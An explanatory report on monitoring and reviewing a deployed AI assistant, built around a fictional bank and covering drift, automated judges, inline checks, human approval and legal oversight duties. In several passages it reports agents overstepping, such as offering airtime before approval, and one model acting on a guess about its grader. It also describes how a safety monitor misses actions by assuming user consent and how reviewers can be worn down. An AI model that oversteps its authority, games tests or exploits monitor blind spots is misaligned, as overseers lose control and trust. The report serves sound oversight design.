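# Evaluating an AI system in parallel with its deployment: testing before release, sampling, drift monitoring and audits

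## What it means to evaluate an AI system while it is in use

Evaluating an AI system means comparing its behaviour with a stated standard. Developers of language models have mostly done this before release, by running the model on a fixed set of tasks and using the scores to decide whether to ship it. A company that deploys an AI assistant to customers gets a second source of evidence, because it can record every real conversation. Staff can read some of those records and software can score many more. This evaluation happens after the customer has an answer, so it runs in parallel with the service without slowing it down.

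Suppose a bank runs such an assistant in its mobile app. (The bank and its figures are fictional.) The assistant handles 20,000 conversations a day with six replies in each, or 120,000 replies. Only 400 of those conversations (2%) concern disputed payments or financial hardship, but an error in one of them can leave someone without rent money.

A *journey* is everything a customer goes through to reach one goal, across messages, tools, channels and handoffs to staff. A dispute may begin in the chat, move to a web form and end two weeks later in a phone call with the disputes team. The bank classes disputes and hardship as *high-risk journeys*, in which an error can cause serious or irreversible harm or breach a legal duty.

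### One request, step by step

A customer writes that they do not recognise a card payment of £240. Within a few seconds:

1. The bank's software adds the message to the earlier turns of the conversation and to a standing set of instructions, the *system prompt*.
2. A search tool retrieves passages from the bank's documents, here the rules on disputed card payments.
3. The language model processes all of this text and calls a tool that looks up the payment. It may call a second tool that blocks the card or opens a dispute case.
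4. The model drafts a reply.
5. Automated tests examine the draft. One of them might stop any reply that contains another customer's account number.
6. The customer receives the reply, and the software stores a record of the exchange.

*τ-Knowledge* (2026) is a close counterpart, a benchmark for customer-service agents (AI systems that take actions as well as produce text). It includes a simulated bank with 698 documents on 71 topics and tools that alter the bank's database. An agent has to find the right policy, apply it properly and call the right tool, and it can fail at any of these steps.

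Steps 1 to 5 make up the *synchronous response path*, which is everything that must finish before the user receives a reply or an action takes effect. The test in step 5 is an *inline check*, an automated test within that path that can block or change a reply or action. The bank could add another inline check before the tool that blocks the card. It could also add a human reviewer there, which the law may require in some cases. The customer has to wait for anything the bank adds to this path.

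Before release, the bank's testers can run the same steps without a real customer. They write a *scenario*, a test case with a starting state, a user goal and written conditions for passing. In one scenario, the account shows two payments of £240, one genuine and one not, and the customer wants the money back. The assistant passes if it opens a case for the right payment and does not promise a refund. A second language model, called a *simulated user*, can play the customer.

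After the reply is sent, the bank can use *asynchronous review*, which means checking an interaction without delaying it. The reviewer works from the *trace*, the full record of the interaction. For the £240 payment, the trace holds the customer's messages, the passage on disputes, the payment lookup and the call that opened the case. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Likewise, a reviewer at the bank has to check the disputes system as well as the chat. The chat record also tends to end with the chat, so a reviewer who wants to see the whole journey must join it to the records of the web form and the phone call.

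People can't read every conversation, because a day's traffic would take 1,000 hours at three minutes each. The bank can therefore use an *automated judge*, a language model that scores interactions against written criteria. One criterion might be that the assistant told the customer the date by which the bank will answer the dispute. Judges also make errors, so people have to check a share of their scores.

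### Why a test before launch does not settle the matter

Language models usually pick each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. Even a small failure rate makes at least one failure likely over enough attempts. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row.

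*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents three times on each of 100 tasks, set in simulated working days across 60 occupations. The best agent solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once but only 50.0% in all three runs. In one task, it played a television programming director whose schedule change displaced an advertiser's show. It passed every check in one run. In the other two, it offered the advertiser replacement airtime before the sales manager had agreed, and in one of those it then tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had received it.

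Results were no better in *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), which ran four models eight times on each of 25 simulated banking tasks that involved conversation with an employee. Claude Opus 5.5 passed two of the tasks on all eight attempts, seven on none, and 16 on only some. A tester who ran each of those 16 once would have marked it as a pass or a fail largely by luck. Both benchmarks use difficult tasks, and Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, so the bank should not expect failure rates like these on simple questions, such as those about opening hours. Variation between attempts is still a problem at much lower failure rates. If the assistant handles a dispute correctly 99 times in 100, a tester who runs a dispute scenario three times will see three passes about 97% of the time. At 400 high-risk conversations a day, the same assistant would fail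 about four customers a day.

A more capable model does not necessarily fix this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share *p* of runs, its consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. They combined this score with other measures across 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

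Customers also write things that no tester thought of. Even a change of wording can matter, and Rabanser and colleagues test whether an agent copes equally well with "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". Simulated users cover only part of this range. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) finds that they are wordier than real users, make fewer grammatical errors and are easier to satisfy. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) finds that they are also more polite and ask more questions. An assistant that does well with them may do worse with a customer who has just lost £240 and types four words with no punctuation.

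Some models also behave as if they know they are being tested. In a development run of Bank-World, Google's Gemini split a single $204 credit into two because it assumed the evaluator needed to see two deposits. The split did the imaginary customer no harm, but the model based it on a guess about the grading, and there would be no grader in live use.

An AI system can change after it has been tested. If the bank's supplier updates the model, a colleague edits the system prompt, or the legal team rewrites the hardship policy, the test results from the spring no longer describe the assistant in use. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) calls a single benchmark score a snapshot for this reason. An upgrade can also make the system worse. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that some teams kept old models running beside new ones because the new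 ones could break their agents' workflows.

*Drift* means a change over time in what users ask, how the system behaves or how its behaviour is scored. After a model update, for example, the bank's assistant might start opening dispute cases without first asking whether the customer knows the shop.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a real instance. Claude Code is the company's programming agent, and over about six weeks three changes made it worse, none of them a change to the model itself:

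- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that the agent does before it answers, in order to cut delays.
- On 26 March it shipped a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. A broader set of tests, run during the later investigation, included one that showed a 3% drop.

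Anthropic says user reports led it to the faults, though at first it could not easily distinguish those reports from ordinary complaints. The bug of 26 March lasted until 10 April. If a fault of that length affected one in 100 of the bank's conversations, about 3,000 conversations would go wrong before the repair. The *exposure* is the number of people who encounter a fault before it is fixed. Reviewing replies after they are sent mainly serves to reduce exposure, since it cannot help the first customer, who has already read the answer.

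### Where the practice comes from

Software companies monitored their live systems long before they ran language models. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) write in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that by 2008 the field was converging on DevOps, which joins software development to operation and builds automated testing and monitoring into both. Machine-learning operations, or MLOps, later did the same for models trained on data. Tracing also comes from earlier software practice. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) describes LangSmith, a popular tracing tool for language-model systems, as an adaptation of the method engineers use to follow one request through many small services.

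The older measurements, however, cover only speed, availability and error rates. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) that a machine-learning system can stay available and return technically valid responses while their quality falls. If the bank's assistant took under two seconds to give a fluent answer with the wrong deadline for disputing a payment, all of those measurements would look normal.

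### How mature the methods are

The report by Rao and colleagues, AI 800-4, is the broadest official survey of the subject. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026, and most of the authors worked in its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They drafted a set of monitoring categories from 23 papers, then held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 people from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 participants in the NIST AI Consortium. The authors put the total at over 250, but these figures add up to 216. Their reading list grew to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. The report describes what practitioners and researchers thought up to the middle of 2025, but the team did not test any monitoring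 methods.

They arrived at six categories, which overlap somewhat:

| Category | What it covers | What the bank would want to see |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The assistant opens a case for the right payment |
| Operational | Whether the service stays steady across its infrastructure | Replies still arrive in seconds on payday |
| Human factors | Whether people get clear interactions of good quality | A customer in arrears understands the options |
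| Security | Where attackers or misusers could get in | Nobody can coax out another person's balance |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | A hardship reply contains what the regulator requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people's lives | Customers in hardship do not sink deeper into debt |

Overall, they find that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still "nascent". Workshop participants complained that they had no standard to monitor against, that it was often unclear what to measure, and that nobody had settled what to do when an anomaly appeared. Other open questions included how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing. Several participants and papers also raised the shortage of reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. The bank has the same problem, because it has no list of correct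 replies to yesterday's 20,000 conversations.

Little had changed by November 2026, when Naveed and colleagues published their review of 94 academic and practitioner sources. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation of it, 24 evaluated it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine tested it in live production. Many of the untested tools may work well, but a bank that buys one has little evidence beyond the vendor's claims. Companies seem to rely on people instead. In the interviews and survey that Pan and colleagues conducted between April and November 2025, 74% of deployed agents depended mainly on human evaluation, and 75% of teams used no formal benchmarks. The researchers recruited respondents largely through their professional networks, and the percentages may have changed since.

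So the bank has to work out its own procedure. It first decides, for each journey, whether a person must see a reply before the customer does, and checks where law or regulation already settles this. It then tests the assistant on scenarios and releases each new version to a few customers before the rest. Once a version is live, staff choose which conversations to review, score them, and track the scores over time to detect drift and find its cause. For disputes and hardship, the bank adds *behavioural audits*, which are planned, in-depth examinations of how the deployed assistant behaves throughout one journey. Few of these methods have a record in live use, so the bank also needs to check how much evidence supports each one.

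## Deciding whether a person must review before the reply is sent

The bank could have a member of staff read each draft and send, edit or reject it before the customer sees anything. Companies that build assistants mostly advise against doing this for every reply. Nobody has written a canonical version of their case, but it usually rests on some mix of four premises:

- A customer in a live chat has to wait for the reviewer, and the wait grows quickly as the reviewer gets busier.
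- There are too many replies for people to read.
- Reviewers who approve one harmless draft after another stop paying attention.
- A company learns more from reviewing afterwards, when the reviewer can choose what to examine and see how the matter ended.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for people who build agents on Amazon's cloud, assumes that reviewers' attention is limited: sending every action to a reviewer "produces rubber-stamp approvals". Fin's *What Is Human-in-the-Loop?*, from a company that sells a customer-service agent, makes the same point and adds one about capacity, warning that a company that holds too many actions for approval will "recreate the queue you built the AI to eliminate". AI Evals FAQ's *What’s the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*, a practitioners' guide, focuses more on delay. It places slow and nuanced judgements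 after the reply and uses them to improve the system.

AWS and Fin both have a person review consequential actions, such as large refunds, before they are taken. A rule that requires advance review only when the law does is looser than either approach, so a bank that adopts it needs better reasons than these guides give.

### Staff and waiting time

Capacity rules out reviewing every reply, but not those about disputes and hardship. At 30 seconds per reply, reading a day's traffic would take 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour shifts without breaks. No bank would pay for that to check routine answers, such as those about opening hours. The 400 high-risk conversations contain only 2,400 replies, which would take 20 hours, or two and a half shifts.

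Thirty seconds may be too little, though. A reviewer who opens the trace, reads the policy passage and looks up the payment might need two minutes, and reviewing the high-risk replies would then take 80 hours a day. Hospitals have some experience of reviewing AI drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In one randomised trial in live use, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system where the software drafted an answer to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, which gave staff more to read.

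The wait depends on how busy the reviewers are. In the simplest model from queueing theory, drafts arrive at random, review times vary randomly (exponentially) around an average *s*, and one reviewer is busy for a share *u* of the time. The mean time from draft to decision is then

*s* / (1 − *u*).

With *s* at 30 seconds, a reviewer who is busy half the time returns a draft after one minute on average. The average rises to two and a half minutes at 80% busy, five at 90%, and ten at 95%. Random arrivals come in bunches, and a reviewer with little idle time takes longer to clear each bunch. The wait is shorter when review times vary less. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, the average at 90% would be about two and three-quarter minutes.

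The bank's high-risk journeys produce 100 replies an hour when spread evenly over 24 hours. One reviewer on duty would be busy 83% of the time, and customers would wait three minutes for each reply. With 8% more replies, or 108 an hour, the reviewer would be busy 90% of the time and the wait would be five minutes. A customer who needs six replies would then wait half an hour in total. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average delay of 14.76 seconds per reply across 680,676 customer-service chats on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. Human staff wrote most of those replies, so involving a person doesn't have to mean a wait of minutes.

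The bank can shorten the queue by paying for a second reviewer. If two reviewers share the 108 replies an hour, the mean time falls to about 38 seconds, but each reviewer is idle for more than half the shift. The bank then pays for 48 hours of work a day to get about 22 hours of reviewing. Delay also matters less outside live chat. Someone who sends a secure message and expects an answer tomorrow loses nothing by waiting five more minutes.

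### Whether reviewers catch errors

Paying for reviewers makes sense only if they notice what is wrong. The largest direct test of this involved Claude Code, a programming agent that used to ask its user's permission before it ran most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A reviewer at the bank who spent 30 seconds on each draft would reach 50 drafts in 25 minutes.

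Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing permission requests with that automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects. An employee whose whole job is to review replies to customers may well take more care. But the drop over a session is a bad sign for any plan that has someone approve replies for a whole shift.

In medicine, researchers have measured *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but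 only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Other estimates are much lower. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computational pathology, reports a rate of about 7% for automation bias in its purest form. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but when it occurred, time pressure seemed to pull people closer to the wrong answer.

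The way a draft presents its evidence may matter as much as the reviewer's experience. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, looked at an AI answer with its sources, and then kept or changed their own. Some first answered correctly and then saw a wrong answer from the AI. They kept their own in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only eight of 23 when they thought a source did. The numbers are small and the sources were not assigned at random, so wrong answers that look well supported may simply be harder to spot. Either way, the bank would face the same difficulty, because a draft with the wrong dispute deadline would probably come with a genuine passage from the bank's own rules. The physicians also had the protection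 of committing to an answer before they saw the AI's, which a reviewer who begins with the draft does not have.

Overall, the physicians did better with the AI than without it, at 82.6% against 70.8%. The bank instead needs to compare the assistant with a reviewer to the assistant alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, comes closer to that comparison. Across 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In a smaller set of 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. An earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found that combining the two helped on tasks where people outperformed the AI and hurt where the AI was better.

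This suggests the bank should ask whether staff or the assistant does each task better. Staff may be better at judging whether a customer in arrears can afford the plan they have agreed to, but are unlikely to be better at quoting a deadline from the rules. A reviewer who second-guesses the assistant on deadlines could make replies worse. Which tasks staff do better will change as models improve.

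Some reviewers do read carefully. In one of the hospital studies Hu and colleagues summarise, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. They were answering patients in their own clinics, usually wrote their own reply, and had no quota of drafts to approve. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports another field experiment at Alibaba, in which service staff could use, change or ignore messages an AI proposed. They worked faster and got better ratings than staff without the tool. However, customers came back with the same problem about as often, and the best performers became slower to reply.

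So the premise about attention holds when people review long runs of similar, mostly harmless drafts, but less well when they are responsible for the case in front of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends its reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because reviewing 500 uses up the attention needed for the dangerous ones. The researchers modelled fatigue without observing any reviewers, so the bank would have to find its own reviewers' limit.

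### What the company learns

When a reviewer edits a draft before it is sent, the bank gets a correction it can use to improve the assistant. Fin counts this as a benefit of approving replies in advance.

Later review does let the reviewer see what happened after the reply, which a reviewer of drafts cannot know. Wang and colleagues found that 43% of chats on Taobao led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. Someone who reads the bank's reply about the £240 payment a week after it was sent can see whether the customer came back, whether the disputes team accepted the case and whether the money arrived. That reviewer can also spend 20 minutes on one conversation without keeping anyone waiting. If the bank wants to learn, it should do some later review, whatever it decides about reviewing replies before they are sent.

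### Harm that comes before the review

Reviewing a reply after it is sent doesn't help a customer who has already acted on a wrong answer. Fin, which favours later review for low-risk work, admits that this approach offers "no opportunity to stop an error before the customer sees it". A customer wrongly told that the time limit for a dispute has passed may give up on the £240 and never write again.

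The bank can estimate how many people a fault will reach:

exposure = conversations per day × share affected × days to detect and correct

If a fault affects 1% of all conversations and the bank takes four days to find and repair it, the fault reaches 20,000 × 0.01 × 4 = 800 people. Finding and repairing it in one day reduces the number to 200. If the same fault affects only the high-risk journeys, it reaches 16 people over four days.

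Those 16 may matter more than the 800. A customer who gets the wrong closing time for a branch wastes a trip, while one who gets the wrong advice about arrears may lose a home. The bank should therefore calculate exposure for each journey and consider which mistakes it could correct afterwards. It can use the traces to find 16 customers whose disputes the assistant mishandled, reopen their cases and refund their fees, but it can do little for a customer whom the assistant encouraged to send savings to a fraudster.

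Reviewing replies before they are sent lowers exposure by the share of errors that reviewers catch. If they catch half, the number of people exposed falls from 16 to eight, and the review takes at least 20 hours of work a day. Reviewers may also notice a recurring mistake on the first morning, and a fault that lasts one day reaches far fewer people than one that lasts four. A bank that gives up advance review needs another way to protect the first customer. It can use automated checks, limits on what the assistant can do, and human approval of a few actions.

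### Inline checks

An inline check can examine all 120,000 replies without fatigue. AI Evals FAQ recommends such checks for clear-cut failures with serious effects, such as leaked personal data. They are typically simple rules or small classifiers, which the guide expects to run in a few milliseconds. The guide's *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs* gives two tests for running a slower evaluator before the reply is sent. The evaluator has to be quick and cheap enough, and the harm from the bad replies it would miss has to be weighed against the nuisance of blocking good ones.

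Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both error rates for a check of this kind. A fast filter looks at each risky action and errs on the side of blocking it. The filter alone stopped 8.5% of harmless actions. In a slower second step, the model reconsiders whatever the filter stops by reasoning about the case, which cut the figure to 0.4%. The trade-off was that the two steps together missed 17% of real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions (about nine of 52). At the same rates, the bank's fast filter alone would stop 10,200 good replies a day and the full system 480. Stopping good replies is tolerable if the assistant then drafts another, but much less so if the conversation ends.

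In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A bank's check could make the same mistake if a customer wrote "just sort it out" and the assistant took this as permission to close an account. Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from the check so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve something.

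Checks need a standard to apply. It's easy to compare the deadline in a draft with the one in the disputes system, but much harder to write a rule that detects a cold or confusing answer to someone who has just lost a job.

### Blocking checks and parallel checks

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes two ways to run an automated check on a customer's message. A blocking check finishes before the main model starts, while a parallel check runs at the same time as the model. If the check takes one second and the model takes four, the customer waits five seconds with a blocking check and four with a parallel one. OpenAI recommends blocking when the cost or risk of starting the model is too high.

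That risk is greatest when the assistant has tools. Suppose a fraudster gets into a customer's chat and asks for a change of address. If the assistant changes the address after half a second and a parallel check recognises the fraud after one second, holding back the reply does not undo the change. The bank can run parallel checks on conversations in which the assistant only looks things up, but it needs a blocking check before any tool that changes a record.

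Some monitors evaluate replies without holding them back. LiveKit, which makes software for voice agents, describes an observer that evaluates each turn of a support call as the conversation happens and passes its findings to the agent. The observer can change what the agent does next, but the caller has already heard the last answer. By this report's definitions, this is asynchronous review with a very short delay, and it protects a customer from the rest of a bad conversation.

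The Taobao experiment shows how well this can work when the monitor alerts a person. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 service workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standard requests while they served other customers themselves. Software monitored the agent's chats and alerted the worker when it detected a problem the agent couldn't solve or a customer who was getting frustrated. Workers could also step in without an alert. Wang and colleagues then matched each of the agent's 11,069 chats with a similar chat handled entirely by a person.

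| What happened in the AI agent's chat | Chats | Length, against human-only chats | Customers who came back within 7 days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one stepped in | 3,874 | 64.6% shorter | No clear difference | 0.86 lower |
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent | 4,879 | 19.1% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | 9.5% longer | 3.2 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
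| Software detected frustration | 954 | 40.8% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |

Workers could rescue a chat when the agent had reached its limits, but mostly not once the customer was angry. They also tried less hard with angry customers, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. The software tended to detect frustration late, whereas workers who stepped in on their own did so earlier. Late intervention may not explain the whole difference, since chats that turned angry may have involved harder problems from the start. Even so, the bank would be unwise to wait for signs of distress before offering a hardship customer a person.

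### Limits on the assistant and approval of actions

The simplest protection is to leave dangerous tools out. If the assistant can open a dispute but has no tool to reject one, neither a customer's wording nor a fault in the model can make it reject one. The bank can limit the tools it does provide by capping the amount or restricting them to the customer's own accounts. AWS advises writing the rules that sort actions by risk as ordinary program logic. A language model that reads the same messages as the assistant can be manipulated in the same way.

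A person can approve the remaining consequential actions while the conversation continues. According to OpenAI, when an assistant built with its software calls a tool that needs approval, the program records the request and pauses without running the tool. The program can store its state for hours, and once a reviewer approves or rejects the request, the same run continues from where it paused. At the bank, the assistant could tell the customer that a colleague will confirm the repayment plan within the hour.

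Approving actions also gives reviewers more time for each decision. If each of the 400 high-risk conversations leads to one action that needs approval, reviewers with 20 hours have three minutes per action, compared with 30 seconds for each of 2,400 replies. People may use that time well. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. Some of those rejections will reflect taste rather than error, but they suggest that people read a plan before they answer.

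Reviewers need to see what an action will do before they approve it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A request to approve a repayment plan should therefore show the monthly amount, the customer's stated income and the relevant rule, not just a tool's name and settings. This information should come from the bank's records wherever possible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns of attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

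The bank also has to decide what happens when no reviewer responds. AWS recommends a time limit and a safe default, which typically means blocking the action. Blocking is the right default for closing an account but the wrong one for freezing a stolen card, because waiting gives the thief more time. Since the bank can unfreeze a card in seconds, the assistant should freeze it at once and let staff check afterwards.

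To keep reviewers attentive, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating them between tasks, choosing people who gain nothing from an approval, and tracking whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. The bank could test reviewers more directly by copying Anthropic's experiment. It would occasionally add a wrong repayment plan to the queue, make sure that approving it has no effect, and count how often reviewers stop it. If they stop only one in seven, the approval step provides little protection.

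Requiring approval for actions doesn't prevent harm caused by the reply itself. A customer may give up on a dispute after reading the wrong deadline, and because the system called no tool, no one was asked to approve anything. The bank can reduce this risk by taking deadlines and amounts directly from its systems and having an inline check reject any draft that contradicts them. For advice that no rule can check, the bank must either have a person review the reply before it is sent or accept the risk of harm.

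### Choosing for each kind of reply and action

Review in advance is worthwhile when an error would be severe, hard to reverse and hard to notice later, when the volume is low enough for reviewers to stay alert, and when staff are better at the task than the assistant. These conditions can hold even where no law requires a reviewer. In one simulated study of cancer care that Hu and colleagues include, about 7% of AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. The model was GPT-4, and newer ones may do better, but a clinic would need strong evidence of that before it let replies go straight to patients. Anthropic, despite its evidence in favour of automated checks, still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

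Fin suggests removing an approval step once the assistant's resolution rate has stayed above a threshold for three months. Resolution rate is the wrong measure for a high-risk journey, because a dispute that a customer wrongly gives up on can look resolved. The bank should instead look at how often reviewers correct the assistant, how serious those corrections are, and whether reviewers catch errors the bank plants to test them.

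The table applies this to the bank. The volumes are invented, and legal duties may override any row.

| Reply or action | Severity of an error | Can the bank reverse it? | Would anyone notice later? | Volume | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer about opening hours | Low | Yes | Usually, the customer | Thousands a day | Send at once and review a sample |
| Freeze on a stolen card | Moderate | Yes, in seconds | Yes, the customer | Dozens a day | Act at once and review afterwards |
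| New dispute case | Moderate | Yes | Yes, the disputes team | Hundreds a day | Act at once, with a blocking check that the payment is the right one |
| Statement of a dispute deadline | High | Only if the customer learns in time | Often not | Hundreds a day | Inline check against the disputes system |
| Repayment plan for a customer in arrears | High | Partly | Perhaps months later | Dozens a day | A person approves the plan before it takes effect |
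| Closure of an account | High | With difficulty | Yes, but too late | A few a day | A person approves the closure |
| Written answer to a bereaved customer about an estate | High | Partly | Often not | A few a day, with no one waiting in a chat | A person reviews the whole reply, even if no law requires it |
| Customer who mentions suicide, or whom a fraudster seems to be coaching | Severe | No | Often not | A few a week | A person takes over the conversation immediately |

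## When law or regulation requires a person before the response

A legal duty can override any of the bank's own choices about review, but rules that mention human oversight differ widely in what they require. A compliance team that takes "oversight" to mean "approval" will hold back replies that the bank could lawfully send at once, while a team that treats a requirement for approval as one for oversight alone will break the law.

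The main thing to look for is when the person has to act:

| Duty | Typical wording | When a person acts | Does the customer wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the act | No action unless a person has confirmed it | Before the reply or action | Yes |
| Power to intervene | Staff must be able to override or stop the system | During use, when they see a reason | Not normally |
| Reconsideration | The customer may ask a person to look again | After the decision, on request | Only for the second decision |
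| Monitoring | The firm must monitor, keep logs and report incidents | Throughout use | No |

Only approval before the act always requires the response to wait for a person. The bank also has to check which decisions trigger the duty, because some rules cover refusals but not approvals.

### Two rules that require approval in advance

FINRA, which regulates US broker-dealers, requires firms to approve some written messages before use and lets them review others afterward, depending on the audience. Under Rule 2210, a message to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a *retail communication*, and a qualified supervisor (a registered principal) must generally approve it before use. A message to 25 or fewer is *correspondence*. Rule 3110 requires firms to supervise correspondence under written procedures, but they can decide how much to review based on risk, and they usually review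 it after sending.

FINRA stated in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, and that a chatbot's messages can be either correspondence or retail communications. An answer written for one investor looks like correspondence. A standard paragraph that the chatbot gives to thousands looks like a retail communication, so a principal would approve it once, before the chatbot uses it. FINRA began reviewing its rulebook in 2025, so a firm should check for later changes.

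California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits a health insurer's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that determination. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The restriction does not cover approvals, so an insurer can let software approve requests immediately and send only possible refusals to a clinician.

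### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

If the bank also serves customers in Ireland, EU law applies to them. The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, a legal class separate from the bank's own high-risk journeys. Annex III lists uses that belong to this class. The most relevant entry for lenders is point 5(b), which covers systems intended "to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). No entry covers disputed card payments, and point 5(b) exempts systems that detect financial fraud. An assistant that only handles disputes is therefore probably outside the class, however much harm its errors can do.

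The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives the example of a system that does not materially influence a decision, and William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* lists narrow procedural tasks among the grounds for exemption. An assistant that only collects payslips for a loan officer might qualify, but the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, such as one that scores applicants.

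Adding a human reviewer doesn't change whether a system is classified as high-risk either. As the law firm Arthur Cox summarises the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement changes neither the system's purpose nor the area of its use.

For systems inside the class, the European Commission's online text of Article 14 sets out what oversight means. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Those people must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

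- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

A person can have all of these powers to intervene without approving each output. Paragraph 5 of the same article supports this reading. It concerns remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example from camera footage. A deployer (an organisation that uses the system) may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement applies "in addition" to the general measures, and it would be pointless if those measures already required people to confirm every output.

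The two-person rule has an exception for police, migration, border and asylum work where the law considers the rule disproportionate. Under Article 26, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, police who use AI to identify someone from footage recorded earlier may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the match. Neither rule applies to a bank whose app compares a customer's face with that customer's stored photograph, because the Act does not treat this as remote identification.

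The power to reverse a decision does little good if the harm comes first. Suppose the bank's system withdraws a customer's overdraft at midnight and the rent payment fails at six. An overseer who starts work at nine is too late to prevent it. Article 14 requires oversight measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so the provider may have to make the system wait for a person's approval before an action like this, although the article doesn't explicitly mention advance approval.

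Some people read the article more strictly for agents. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a forum hosted by the Commission, argues that oversight has to cover each consequential action. Its example is an agent that may read, export and delete data, where each call looks harmless but the sequence can amount to theft. The example is good, though the post promotes a software tool and has no legal authority. Even this reading does not require a person to approve every action. Software would permit each action, deny it or send it to a person, and record the reason. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post in the comments, compares this to banks' fraud checks, which score every payment and send only a small fraction to staff. At the bank, that would be an inline check with human approval for the riskiest actions.

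### Monitoring and incident reports

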